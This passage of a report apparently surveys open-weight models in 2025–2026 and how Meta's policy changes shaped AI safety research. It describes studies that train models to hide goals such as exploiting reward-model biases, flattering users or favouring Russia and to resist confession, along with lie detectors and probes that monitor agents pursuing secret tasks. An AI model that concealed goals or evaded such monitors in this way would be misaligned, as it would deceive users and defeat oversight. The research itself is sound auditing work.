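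OpenAI is the main exception. It published two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in the second half of 2025. To judge such newcomers fairly, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size at the same age. Their "relative adoption metric" is

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where *D* is the number of downloads of model *m* after *t* days, and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in its size class *b* had at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of that tenth place. After 180 days gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3. DeepSeek V3.2, a stronger name among people who follow open models, stayed below 1 throughout. The metric still counts raw downloads, with all their faults, but it suggests that an American supplier can gain users quickly when it releases a good model of a practical size.

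### How dependable the new suppliers are

Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and its policy has changed direction more than once.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Not published |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Published |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Not published |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Promised for the week after release |
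| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Published |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Not published; smaller versions promised |

In *The open-source runway*, a newsletter article from April, Jordamøn (2026) described Alibaba's steady withdrawal from open frontier releases. According to the article, Alibaba had kept every frontier release behind its API since Qwen3-Max and would publish only models in "developer-friendly sizes". Jordamøn attributes this to Alibaba's goal of earning $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that open models bring customers to the cloud business, because developers who start with a local model later need computing power for their products. Alibaba therefore has a commercial reason to publish small models and sell access to large ones.

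Not every frontier release had stayed closed. In February, Alibaba published the weights of a 397-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus on some tests, The Decoder reported at the time. In August, Alibaba promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.

Three months later Alibaba had returned to a closed flagship. It released Qwen4-Max without weights and planned a smaller version, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026), a news agency report of 17 November. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba also strengthened its security measures after several incidents raised fears about what attackers could do with open-weight models, but doesn't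 give this as the reason for withholding the weights. As with Meta, commercial and safety motives would lead to the same decision.

Alibaba's smaller models matter more to most laboratories than its flagship. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up 4,800 GB at 16 bits, more than Meta's unreleased Behemoth. Qwen3.8-27B takes 54 GB and fits on one data-centre card. It collected "likes" on Hugging Face at a record speed, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the site's autumn report. That is about what the summer rate of roughly 200 new derivatives a day would produce, so Alibaba's closed releases had not visibly slowed the use of its open ones.

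The older open Qwen models also have better licence terms than Llama. Alibaba released most of the models that made the family popular under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the files for almost any purpose. Unlike Meta's Llama 4 licence, it doesn't withhold rights from people living in the European Union. Neither licence commits the developer to releasing another model.

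Google and OpenAI have been more predictable in recent years because both have kept their open models separate from their flagships. Google sells access to Gemini and publishes Gemma, and OpenAI does the same with its GPT models and gpt-oss. Researchers choosing Gemma have known from the start that it will trail Gemini. But open models are a sideline for both companies, and OpenAI has the shorter record. It released its two gpt-oss models after years of publishing no large language models, so nobody knows from experience yet how often it will replace them.

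By late 2026 the three companies had converged on keeping their strongest models closed and publishing smaller ones, much as Axios had reported in April that Meta intended to do. A researcher who moved from Llama to Qwen to escape Meta's change of policy would have ended up with a policy that looked much the same, but with a far better supply of recent small models.

Researchers who change models still depend on Hugging Face, the site through which nearly all of these companies distribute their files. In September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has opened a competition investigation. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had championed open models, resigned in November,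 and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by promising to keep supporting them. Nvidia publishes its own open models, so if the deal goes through, Alibaba, Google and Meta will distribute theirs through a competitor.

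## 2025 to 2026: what changed for safety researchers who used Llama

Safety researchers still had the Llama models they had downloaded, but for each new project they had to decide whether to keep building on Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's newest dense model when Llama 4 came out, or start again on another company's model. In papers published between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers made both choices. These papers are examples and don't show how common each choice was. Most address the related problems of detecting when a model lies and auditing a model for hidden behaviour.

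### Studies that stayed on Llama 3.3 70B

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and three found it. Outsiders could not study the model because it was a version of the closed Claude Haiku. In December Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B and published the weights and training data with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

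The model's hidden goal is to get high scores from the reward model used in its training by exploiting that reward model's supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team first fine-tuned Llama on invented documents describing 52 such biases. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts. Finally, they trained it to conceal the goal when questioned, after which it almost never revealed the goal to an automated interrogator.

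The team gives no reason for choosing Llama, but the interpretability company Goodfire had published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, so the team could look inside its model without training its own autoencoders. It found one feature that became active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. The team did not run its own auditing contest, so it does not know whether the feature would have led an investigator to the hidden goal.

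The Llama version also behaved differently from Anthropic's original. Anthropic's auditors could get their model to reveal its goal by having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant", which worked in 11.4% of samples. This almost never worked on the Llama version. The change of base model may not be the cause, because the team also replaced Anthropic's reinforcement learning with a simpler method that open-source software supports better.

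Two months later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published a much larger set in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

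An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had a second model write many varied text fragments for the model being tested to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations were less useful, though they sometimes beat ordinary chat. For example, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with Goodfire's autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

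Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from one base model and that "tool effectiveness may differ on other models". They also trained the 14 behaviours into Qwen 3 14B with the same data and methods. The resulting models showed the behaviours and seldom confessed, so the training method works outside Llama, but the comparison of tools covers only the Llama models.

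Other studies used Llama beside its competitors. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked how a model represents its usual character, the helpful assistant, as opposed to the other characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 1,200 prompts in each. Averaging a model's activations over its answers in role *i* gives a vector *r*ᵢ, and the "assistant axis" is the difference

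*a* = *h̄*_assistant − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where *h̄*_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as itself. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models readier to abandon that identity, and keeping them within a normal range along *a* reduced harmful answers.

The main dimension of variation between roles was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. On the second dimension, Qwen and Llama still agreed closely (0.89), but Gemma did not match either (below 0.61). If the team had used only Llama, it could not have known which findings the models shared. The team also could not use Llama 3.3 to test whether the axis exists before chat training, because Meta never published a base version. Lu and colleagues used Gemma instead, and its base and chat versions gave almost identical results.

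*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, June 2026) tested whether five open models would help with harmful requests in seven areas, including human trafficking and surveillance. Llama 3.3 70B was the least willing, giving substantial help with 16.0% of the requests on average, while Mistral Nemo 12B helped with 57.4%. Llama refused every request about environmental crime but helped with about half of those about surveillance. It was the study's only large model, as the other four had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Llama also graded 140 of the other models' answers as a check on the main judge, Gemma 3 27B, and the two agreed in 94.9% of cases on whether the model had complied.

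### Studies that chose newer models

The fullest argument for leaving Llama is in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), by three researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. They wanted to test lie detectors on models that had learned to lie in training. They define a lie as a false statement that the model itself believes to be false, so a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. If it has come to believe the claim, or has learned to repeat it by reflex with no belief behind it, a detector would be right not to flag the claim.

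Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They suspect the choice of base model is part of the reason. Llama 3.3 70B was the most widely used base model, and in their tests it had "limited introspective capacity", meaning it reported unreliably on itself. They also note that Artificial Analysis ranks it below Qwen 3.5 2B with reasoning. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen's weights take 4 GB and Llama's take 140 GB.

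The team built 13 new organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, both reasoning models, adapting four behaviours from AuditBench and adding others. Because these models reason in writing, the team could discard training examples in which the reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief. It then tested whether the models acted on the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model trained to secretly believe that its user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates "I was very pleased" into French. The Qwen 3.6 organisms acted on their hidden belief about gender in 78% of such cases and the Qwen 3.5 ones in 60%. A comparable organism from *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 set of tests for lie detectors, did so in 49%.

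The detectors looked worse when the labels were more trustworthy. Cooney and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard probe scored 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie and 0.52 on the new organisms. Their own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected for organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie. The 13 organisms were also built from two closely related Qwen models, so the study has a limitation similar to AuditBench's.

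Cadenza Labs and NDIF, the shared service for studying large open models, ran a lie-detection contest in July 2026 that did not include Llama. The target models were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an open research group that competed, wrote afterwards that outsiders can now study lie detection because open models have "recently become powerful enough" that it makes sense to ask whether they deceive. It added that researchers also need models they can run with reasonable resources.

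Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) picked their model for a narrower reason. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, they tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to recognise its own lies. Qwen3-235B already did this almost perfectly when simply asked, which left little to improve. Gemma 3 did it unevenly, "providing headroom for improvement", so they fine-tuned Gemma. It became very good at recognising the kinds of lie it had trained on, but barely improved on other kinds.

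In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, working mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether probes could monitor modern AI agents. They used recent models at the large end of the size range: Qwen3.5 in versions of up to 397 billion parameters, Nemotron 3 Super and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. When an agent pursued a secret task alongside its ordinary one, their best probe reached 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also report strong results in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

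| Study | Date | Main models | Llama's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues | December 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | The only model |
| Lu and colleagues | January 2026 | Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | One of three |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | February 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 14B copies | The main model |
| Bugaud | June 2026 | Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek R1 | One of five, and second judge |
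| Cooney and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Considered and rejected as a base |
| Contest described by EleutherAI | July 2026 | Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Nemotron 3 Super | None |
| Hopkins and colleagues | August 2026 | Gemma 3, with Qwen3 and gpt-oss for comparison | Not the model they fine-tuned |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | October 2026 | Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Kimi K3 | Not among the main models |

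The order of the studies' dates suggests that researchers moved away from Llama during 2026, which fits the wider data on new derivatives, where Llama's share had settled at about 10%. Eight studies chosen for their relevance can't show how fast they moved. It is more telling that researchers who left Llama usually explained their choice, while those who stayed mostly did not, which is how people tend to treat a default.

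### What changed in practice

The old weights remained useful. Bugaud could run Llama 3.3 70B, rounded to 4 bits, on local hardware a year and a half after its release. Old models also let researchers correct old findings. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 study of deception probes, they found a mistake in how the published code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate, from at least 96% to 73.2%.

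The lack of a newer Llama of similar size mattered because some findings depend on how capable the model is. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four did better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same improvement as they moved to larger models. A researcher who tested only on Llama 3.3 70B might therefore have been too pessimistic about probes. They could also have been too optimistic, since a stronger model may hide things that a weaker one cannot.

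Meta did not release the reasoning model it had announced, and this closed off one method for safety researchers who used Llama. Cooney and colleagues check a model's beliefs by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Llama 3.3 doesn't write any unless someone trains it to. Datasets that draw on older models have the same limitation. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts to train their probes, and they list as a weakness that only 5.5% contain any reasoning, because most of the examples came from models that don't reason.

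Ready-made sparse autoencoder tools for newer models arrived late. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites two sets, Google's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, which includes autoencoders for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Model | Released | Ready-made autoencoders | Delay | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Llama Scope, October 2024 | 3 months | Outside researchers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Goodfire, January 2025 | 1 month | An outside company |
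| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 months | Google |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | 13 months | Alibaba |

Smaller or partial sets for the newer models may have appeared earlier, but a group that wanted full coverage of a 2025 model had to train its own set or wait much longer than Llama users had in 2024. That helps explain why auditing studies were still using Llama 3.3 70B in early 2026. The newer sets also come from the models' own developers, so researchers who use them rely on one company for both the model and the tools for studying it.

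Researchers who use probes and autoencoders probably lost little when hosting companies dropped models, because they already run the weights themselves or go through a service like NDIF. The exposed projects are behavioural studies that use rented models, as Sarkar's did. How many safety studies lost a hosted Llama model is unknown.

Several of these studies depend more on closed models than on Meta. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues generated their training conversations with a version of Claude Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests, which most outside teams probably can't get. Cooney and colleagues used Claude to write questions and GPT-5.5 to edit the training transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 and other API models out of one comparison because those models blocked too many requests. Anyone extending this work needs those models, or substitutes for them, whichever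 open model they study.

### A worked example: moving from Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen 3.6 27B

A team might have 56 model organisms like those in *AuditBench*, a deception probe and Goodfire's autoencoders, all for Llama 3.3 70B, and want to move to Qwen 3.6 27B. The new model is easier to run because its weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits, compared with 140 GB for Llama. Published papers seldom report how much money or how many GPU-hours such a move takes, but they do report amounts of data and training settings, which are enough for a rough inventory of the work.

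The organisms are adapters, small add-ons trained by a method known as LoRA. For each weight matrix *W* the team trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix *W* and the rank of 64 that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together hold about 1 million numbers, compared with 67 million in *W*. The adapter is a correction to one particular *W*, so it doesn't work on another model even if the shapes match, and a team that switches models has to retrain every adapter. The AuditBench design has 84 adapters, 28 for the behaviours and 56 for resisting confession. With batches of eight examples and one pass through the data, each behaviour takes 750 training steps from conversations and 5,000 from documents, or 80,500 steps for all 14 behaviours.

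The training data can be reused, because Claude, not Llama, wrote the conversations and documents about the fictitious PRISM-4, including the attempts to extract a confession. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reused it for their Qwen copies. A team that had built the hidden-goal organism instead would have to collect and score part of its training data again on Qwen, because that part consists of answers sampled from the half-trained Llama, six for each prompt. Training may also fail to produce some behaviours in Qwen. Cooney and colleagues had to leave out one of their AuditBench-style organisms because the Qwen 3.5 27B version did not lie consistently enough.

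Whether a probe's training data carries over depends on where the labels come from. Hollinsworth and colleagues train on pairs

(*h*(*C*, *r*), *ℓ*(*C*, *r*))

where *C* is the conversation so far, *r* is the reply, *h* is the model's activations and *ℓ* is a label that records whether the reply contains a falsehood. They chose cases in which the conversation itself shows that the reply is false. A new model changes *h* but not *ℓ*, so the team can run Qwen over the same 163,016 transcripts and fit a new probe. They also specify which layers to read as fractions of the model's depth, from 30% to 90%, so the recipe doesn't assume a particular number of layers.

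Other probes need labels that depend on what the model believes, so the labels change with the model. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples of models' own lies and honest answers, asking each question neutrally to learn what the model believed and then again under pressure. When GPT-5 checked the candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed. A team that relies on such data has to repeat both the questioning and the checking when it changes models. Fitting the probes is easier. Cooney and colleagues trained three detectors separately for each of their 31 models and 13 organisms, for a total of at least 132 detectors.

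The team cannot reuse the autoencoders or the labels that Goodfire published for their features. If Qwen-Scope covers the model size the team wants, the team can start with its autoencoders. Otherwise it must train its own. *When Safety Speaks a Language* describes doing this for two smaller models with the same configuration. A 27-billion-parameter model would take more compute per layer.

| Asset on Llama 3.3 70B | Carries over | Must be redone |
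|---|---|---|
| 56 model organisms | Conversations, documents and interrogation transcripts | 84 adapters, plus checks that each behaviour took hold |
| Deception probe | Transcripts whose labels don't depend on the model | Activations, the probe and its alarm threshold; all labels based on the model's beliefs |
| Sparse autoencoders | The training recipe | The autoencoders and the names of their features |
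| Steering vectors | The prompts that define them | The vectors, the choice of layer and the strength |
| Audit results | The investigator and its instructions | Up to 11,648 investigations |

Rerunning the experiments may cost more than rebuilding the models. For AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 investigations. At 25,000 tokens per investigation, the investigator alone writes about 290 million tokens. The tools also need tuning first. The team chose its steering strengths by testing nine values on 20 questions and 12 Llama model organisms, which took 2,160 answers for each type of vector. The best values for Llama are unlikely to be the best for Qwen too.

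After these changes, the team can no longer compare its new results directly with its old ones. If autoencoders helped the investigator on Llama but not on Qwen, the cause could be the new model, the retrained organisms or the new autoencoders. Differences between models can be large. EleutherAI reports that on one of the two test sets in the July 2026 contest, a simple type of probe scored an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen 3.5, 0.812 on Gemma 3 and 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, on Nemotron 3 Super. A language model that judged the same conversations by reading them scored between 0.949 and 0.970 on all three. Changing the model seems to affect text-only methods much less than methods that read activations, although Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that larger datasets and more flexible probes can narrow the gap.

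The team still has the Llama weights, so it can recover part of the comparison by running a few experiments on both models. It can also save some work by downloading what others have published. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published their Qwen 3 14B model organisms, and Cooney and colleagues published their 13 model organisms and trained detectors for Qwen 3.5 and 3.6.

A team that upgraded without changing supplier would also face almost everything in this inventory. If Meta had released a new dense 70-billion-parameter model in 2025, its users would have needed new adapters, probes and autoencoders for it too. Cooney and colleagues trained separate detectors even for Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, two versions of one family at the same size. The exception is a new version made only by further training an old one, such as the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which can use most of Llama Scope. Staying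 with one supplier still has some value, because the team already knows the models and doesn't have to read another licence.

### What researchers say about the change

The researchers above seem much more indifferent to Meta's change of policy than harmed by it. None of them gives it as a reason for using Llama or for dropping it. Cooney and colleagues come closest to passing judgment on Llama, and they complain that Llama 3.3 70B is old, weak by current standards and poor at reporting on itself. EleutherAI describes the newer open models as an opportunity and doesn't mention Llama's absence as a loss. Hopkins and colleagues choose a model according to what suits the experiment.

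This is still weak evidence. A researcher who gave up on a project because the next Llama never came would have had nothing to publish, and papers usually include only a sentence or two on the choice of model. A survey of safety researchers would be the obvious way to find out about abandoned work or months spent rebuilding tools, but nobody seems to have done one.

The best-documented harm was to researchers who stayed with Llama. If Cooney and colleagues are right that many model organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B did not hold the beliefs they were meant to hide, then some published tests of lie detectors used unreliable labels, and the detectors' successes and failures on those tests don't show what they seemed to. Meta's policy is not an obvious cause of this problem, because DeepSeek had published an open reasoning model in January 2025, before any of this work appeared, and researchers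 could have switched earlier. A new Llama might have led them to switch sooner, but Goodfire's autoencoders and the growing number of published model organisms gave them good reasons to keep using the old one.

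## April to December 2026: Meta closes its best models and opens others

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which the press had called Avocado. Anyone could use it in Meta's app and on its website, and selected customers could use it through an API, but nobody outside the company could download it. Meta then published the weights of two other Muse models, one in August and one in October, and kept its strongest models closed. By then safety researchers were working with old Llama models, Qwen, Gemma and others, and the two releases gave them a chance to return to Meta's models.

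### Seven months of Muse models

Muse Spark is a reasoning model that reads images as well as text. Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. It got that figure by training a series of small models, fitting a curve relating compute to performance, and comparing how much compute each training recipe needed to reach the same level. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Spark as leading some health and multimodal benchmarks but falling short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision.

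Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July the software engineer Addy Osmani described a sense of loss among developers who had built on Llama. He found Meta's decision understandable given the competitive, safety and regulatory pressures, but hoped Meta would revisit it. The same month Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and began selling access through its API, as Bloomberg's unnamed sources had predicted in December.

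Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the family, on 10 August. It is a dense model with 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. The release came sixteen months after Llama 4, while the longest gap between Llama versions in 2023 and 2024 was nine months.

On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable models. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had released in August. On 9 November it launched Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for repetitive work. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) lists Ember as available through Meta's API, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, and does not mention a download.

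| Date (2026) | Model | Weights | How people get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Not published | Meta's app and website, private API preview |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not published | Paid access through Meta's API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published | Download under Apache 2.0 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published in October, after further training | Meta's own services at first |
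| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | Not published | Meta's API and coding tool for Wonder; the coding tool for Wonder Full |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Published | Download under the Muse Model License, or through hosting companies |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | None reported | Meta's API, Google Cloud, Oracle Cloud |

### Why Meta keeps some models closed

When Muse Spark Open came out, Alexandr Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. TechCentral.ie reported the remark in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg. Wang was plainer than Zuckerberg, who told investors in July 2025 only that Meta would not open everything.

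The security reason is easy to follow, because users can train away an open model's safeguards and Meta cannot take the weights back. It is less clear what Wang meant by performance. He may have meant that Meta's best results give it an advantage it does not want to share with competitors, which would match Zuckerberg's earlier remark about helping them.

Wang's explanation doesn't fit Muse Ember well. Ember is far less advanced than Meta's best model and scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, so security concerns seem unlikely to be why it is closed. However, Meta sells Ember for $0.10 per million input tokens and markets it to businesses on price, and free weights would let any hosting company undercut it. Meta may still release the weights later, as it did with Spark 1.2.

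The licences support the same reading. Meta put Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone host the model and charge for it. Spark Open is a version of a model that Meta sells, and its licence requires larger companies to make a deal with Meta before they sell access to Spark Open.

TechCentral.ie suggests a regulatory motive too. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. That could be one reason Meta gave Glimmer a standard open-source licence. The exemption explains little about Spark Open, because its commercial restrictions probably disqualify it as open source and its size makes it a likely candidate for the systemic-risk category.

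Wang cited China to explain why Meta publishes any models. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. An editorial in The Indian Express, *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, likewise treats Spark Open as an attempt to regain ground lost to Chinese developers. Zuckerberg's own statements are in tension with Meta's policy of keeping its best models closed. According to TechCentral.ie, he suggested on a podcast shortly before the release that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

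### How far the open models trail

Meta released Spark 1.2 in August and published its weights as Spark Open in mid-October, only about two months later. By then Meta already had Spark 1.3, but Meta's PyTorch team writes in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Spark Open "shares the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3", so the two versions differ only in their later training.

The gap to Wonder is of a different kind, since Meta built both Wonder models on larger base models. Meta tried to measure what this adds. It gave Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full two groups of tasks, one representing the work it had targeted in post-training and one it had not targeted, and ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. Plotting the second score against the first gives a line for each model, roughly

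*y* = *a* + *bx*

where *x* is the score on targeted tasks and *y* the score on untargeted ones. Meta reports that both models improve on unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate as they reason longer, so *b* is about the same, but that *a* is higher for Wonder Full. At an equal score on familiar tasks, Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar ones.

Meta attributes the difference to the stronger base model. The experiment can't establish this, because it compares only two models, which may differ in other ways, and Meta chose the tasks. If Meta is right, ordinary benchmarks understate the gap between Spark Open and Wonder, because they mostly test the kinds of task that developers target. Outsiders would also be unable to close the gap with further fine-tuning. This kind of lag is more worrying for safety researchers, who often study how a model behaves in situations it wasn't trained for.

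Meta's open models also trail other companies' open models. Meta calls Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that leaves out Chinese models and, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) points out, rests on Meta's own release tests. In those tests, Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85, but Spark Open did better at choosing and using tools. The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on coding tasks in a terminal. A group that wants the strongest open model to experiment on would still choose a Chinese one.

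### Muse Glimmer as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B

Glimmer is the Muse model most likely to matter to a university laboratory. The table compares the memory needs of both open Muse models with those of the Llama model they might replace, using the memory rule and the planning estimate for full training.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 70 | 30 | 816 |
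| Active parameters (billions) | 70 | 30 | 42 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 60 GB | 1,632 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 70 GB | 30 GB | 816 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 35 GB | 15 GB | 408 GB |
| Full training | 2,800 GB | 1,200 GB | 32,640 GB |

Glimmer fits on one 80 GB data-centre card at 16 bits and on a consumer card at 4 bits. It scores 83.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with its reasoning effort set to high, while Meta reported 50.5 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. It gives researchers the open reasoning model that Meta announced with Llama 4 but never released.

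*Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports what the site's engineers needed to adapt the model with its weights at 16 bits.

| Task | GPUs with 80 GB each |
|---|---|
| Running the model | 1 |
| Training an adapter on examples | 1, processing one example at a time |
| Training all the weights on examples | 8 |
| Training an adapter by reinforcement learning | 1, but slowly; 8 for a faster setup |
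| Training all the weights by reinforcement learning | Usually more than 8 |

Eight such cards hold 640 GB, about half of the planning estimate, so the estimate looks high for a model of this size. The second row covers the kind of training that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used for their 56 model organisms. A group with one good card could repeat that training on Glimmer, though slowly. Reinforcement learning is harder, which matters to anyone who wants a flaw to emerge from a badly chosen reward, as it did in Anthropic's original hidden-goal model, rather than from examples that demonstrate it.

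In 39 of Glimmer's 52 layers, each token can draw directly only on the 2,048 tokens before it. In the other 13, which are every fourth layer, it can draw on the whole text. Information from the start of a long transcript must therefore reach distant tokens through one of those 13 layers, or pass through intermediate tokens in the others. The 13 layers with full access are a good place to start activation patching when tracing how the model uses an early instruction.

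This design also saves memory on long texts. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculates in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the model stores 52 KiB of intermediate results for each token, compared with 64 KiB for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 KiB for Google's Gemma 4 31B. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 GB for Glimmer and 86 GB for Gemma, before any saving from the layers that look back only a short way. Glimmer's weights take up 60 GB, so a researcher with an 80 GB card could run it on long agent transcripts with memory to spare.

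The case for choosing Glimmer over Qwen3.6 27B is weaker. Glimmer leads on 12 of the 22 capability benchmarks that Hugging Face lists for both models, and Qwen leads on 10. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis puts Glimmer slightly behind. Glimmer did better than Qwen on the two safety tests in the list. Instructions hidden in an agent's material succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer and 40.3% against Qwen, and Glimmer disclosed private information inappropriately about half as often. Gemma 4 did better than both on each test, though it was somewhat less useful on the underlying tasks.

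Qwen's main advantage is that researchers have already built on it. By the time Glimmer came out, Cooney and colleagues had published model organisms and trained lie detectors for Qwen 3.6 27B, and a group that moved to Glimmer would have had to make its own. Ready-made sparse autoencoders for earlier models took one to 13 months to appear, and similar delays would put Glimmer's between September 2026 and September 2027.

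Glimmer also comes without a base version, which Llama users had relied on. Hugging Face describes only the finished model, compressed copies of it and a small helper model that speeds up generation. Researchers can't compare the model before and after its chat training, as they could with Llama 3.1 8B. Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger Muse model, so some of Glimmer's behaviour may come from a teacher whose exact version outsiders do not have.

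Glimmer's clearest improvement over Llama 4 is its Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a doctoral student in Berlin download the model on their own account, switch off its refusals and publish the result.

### Running Muse Spark Open

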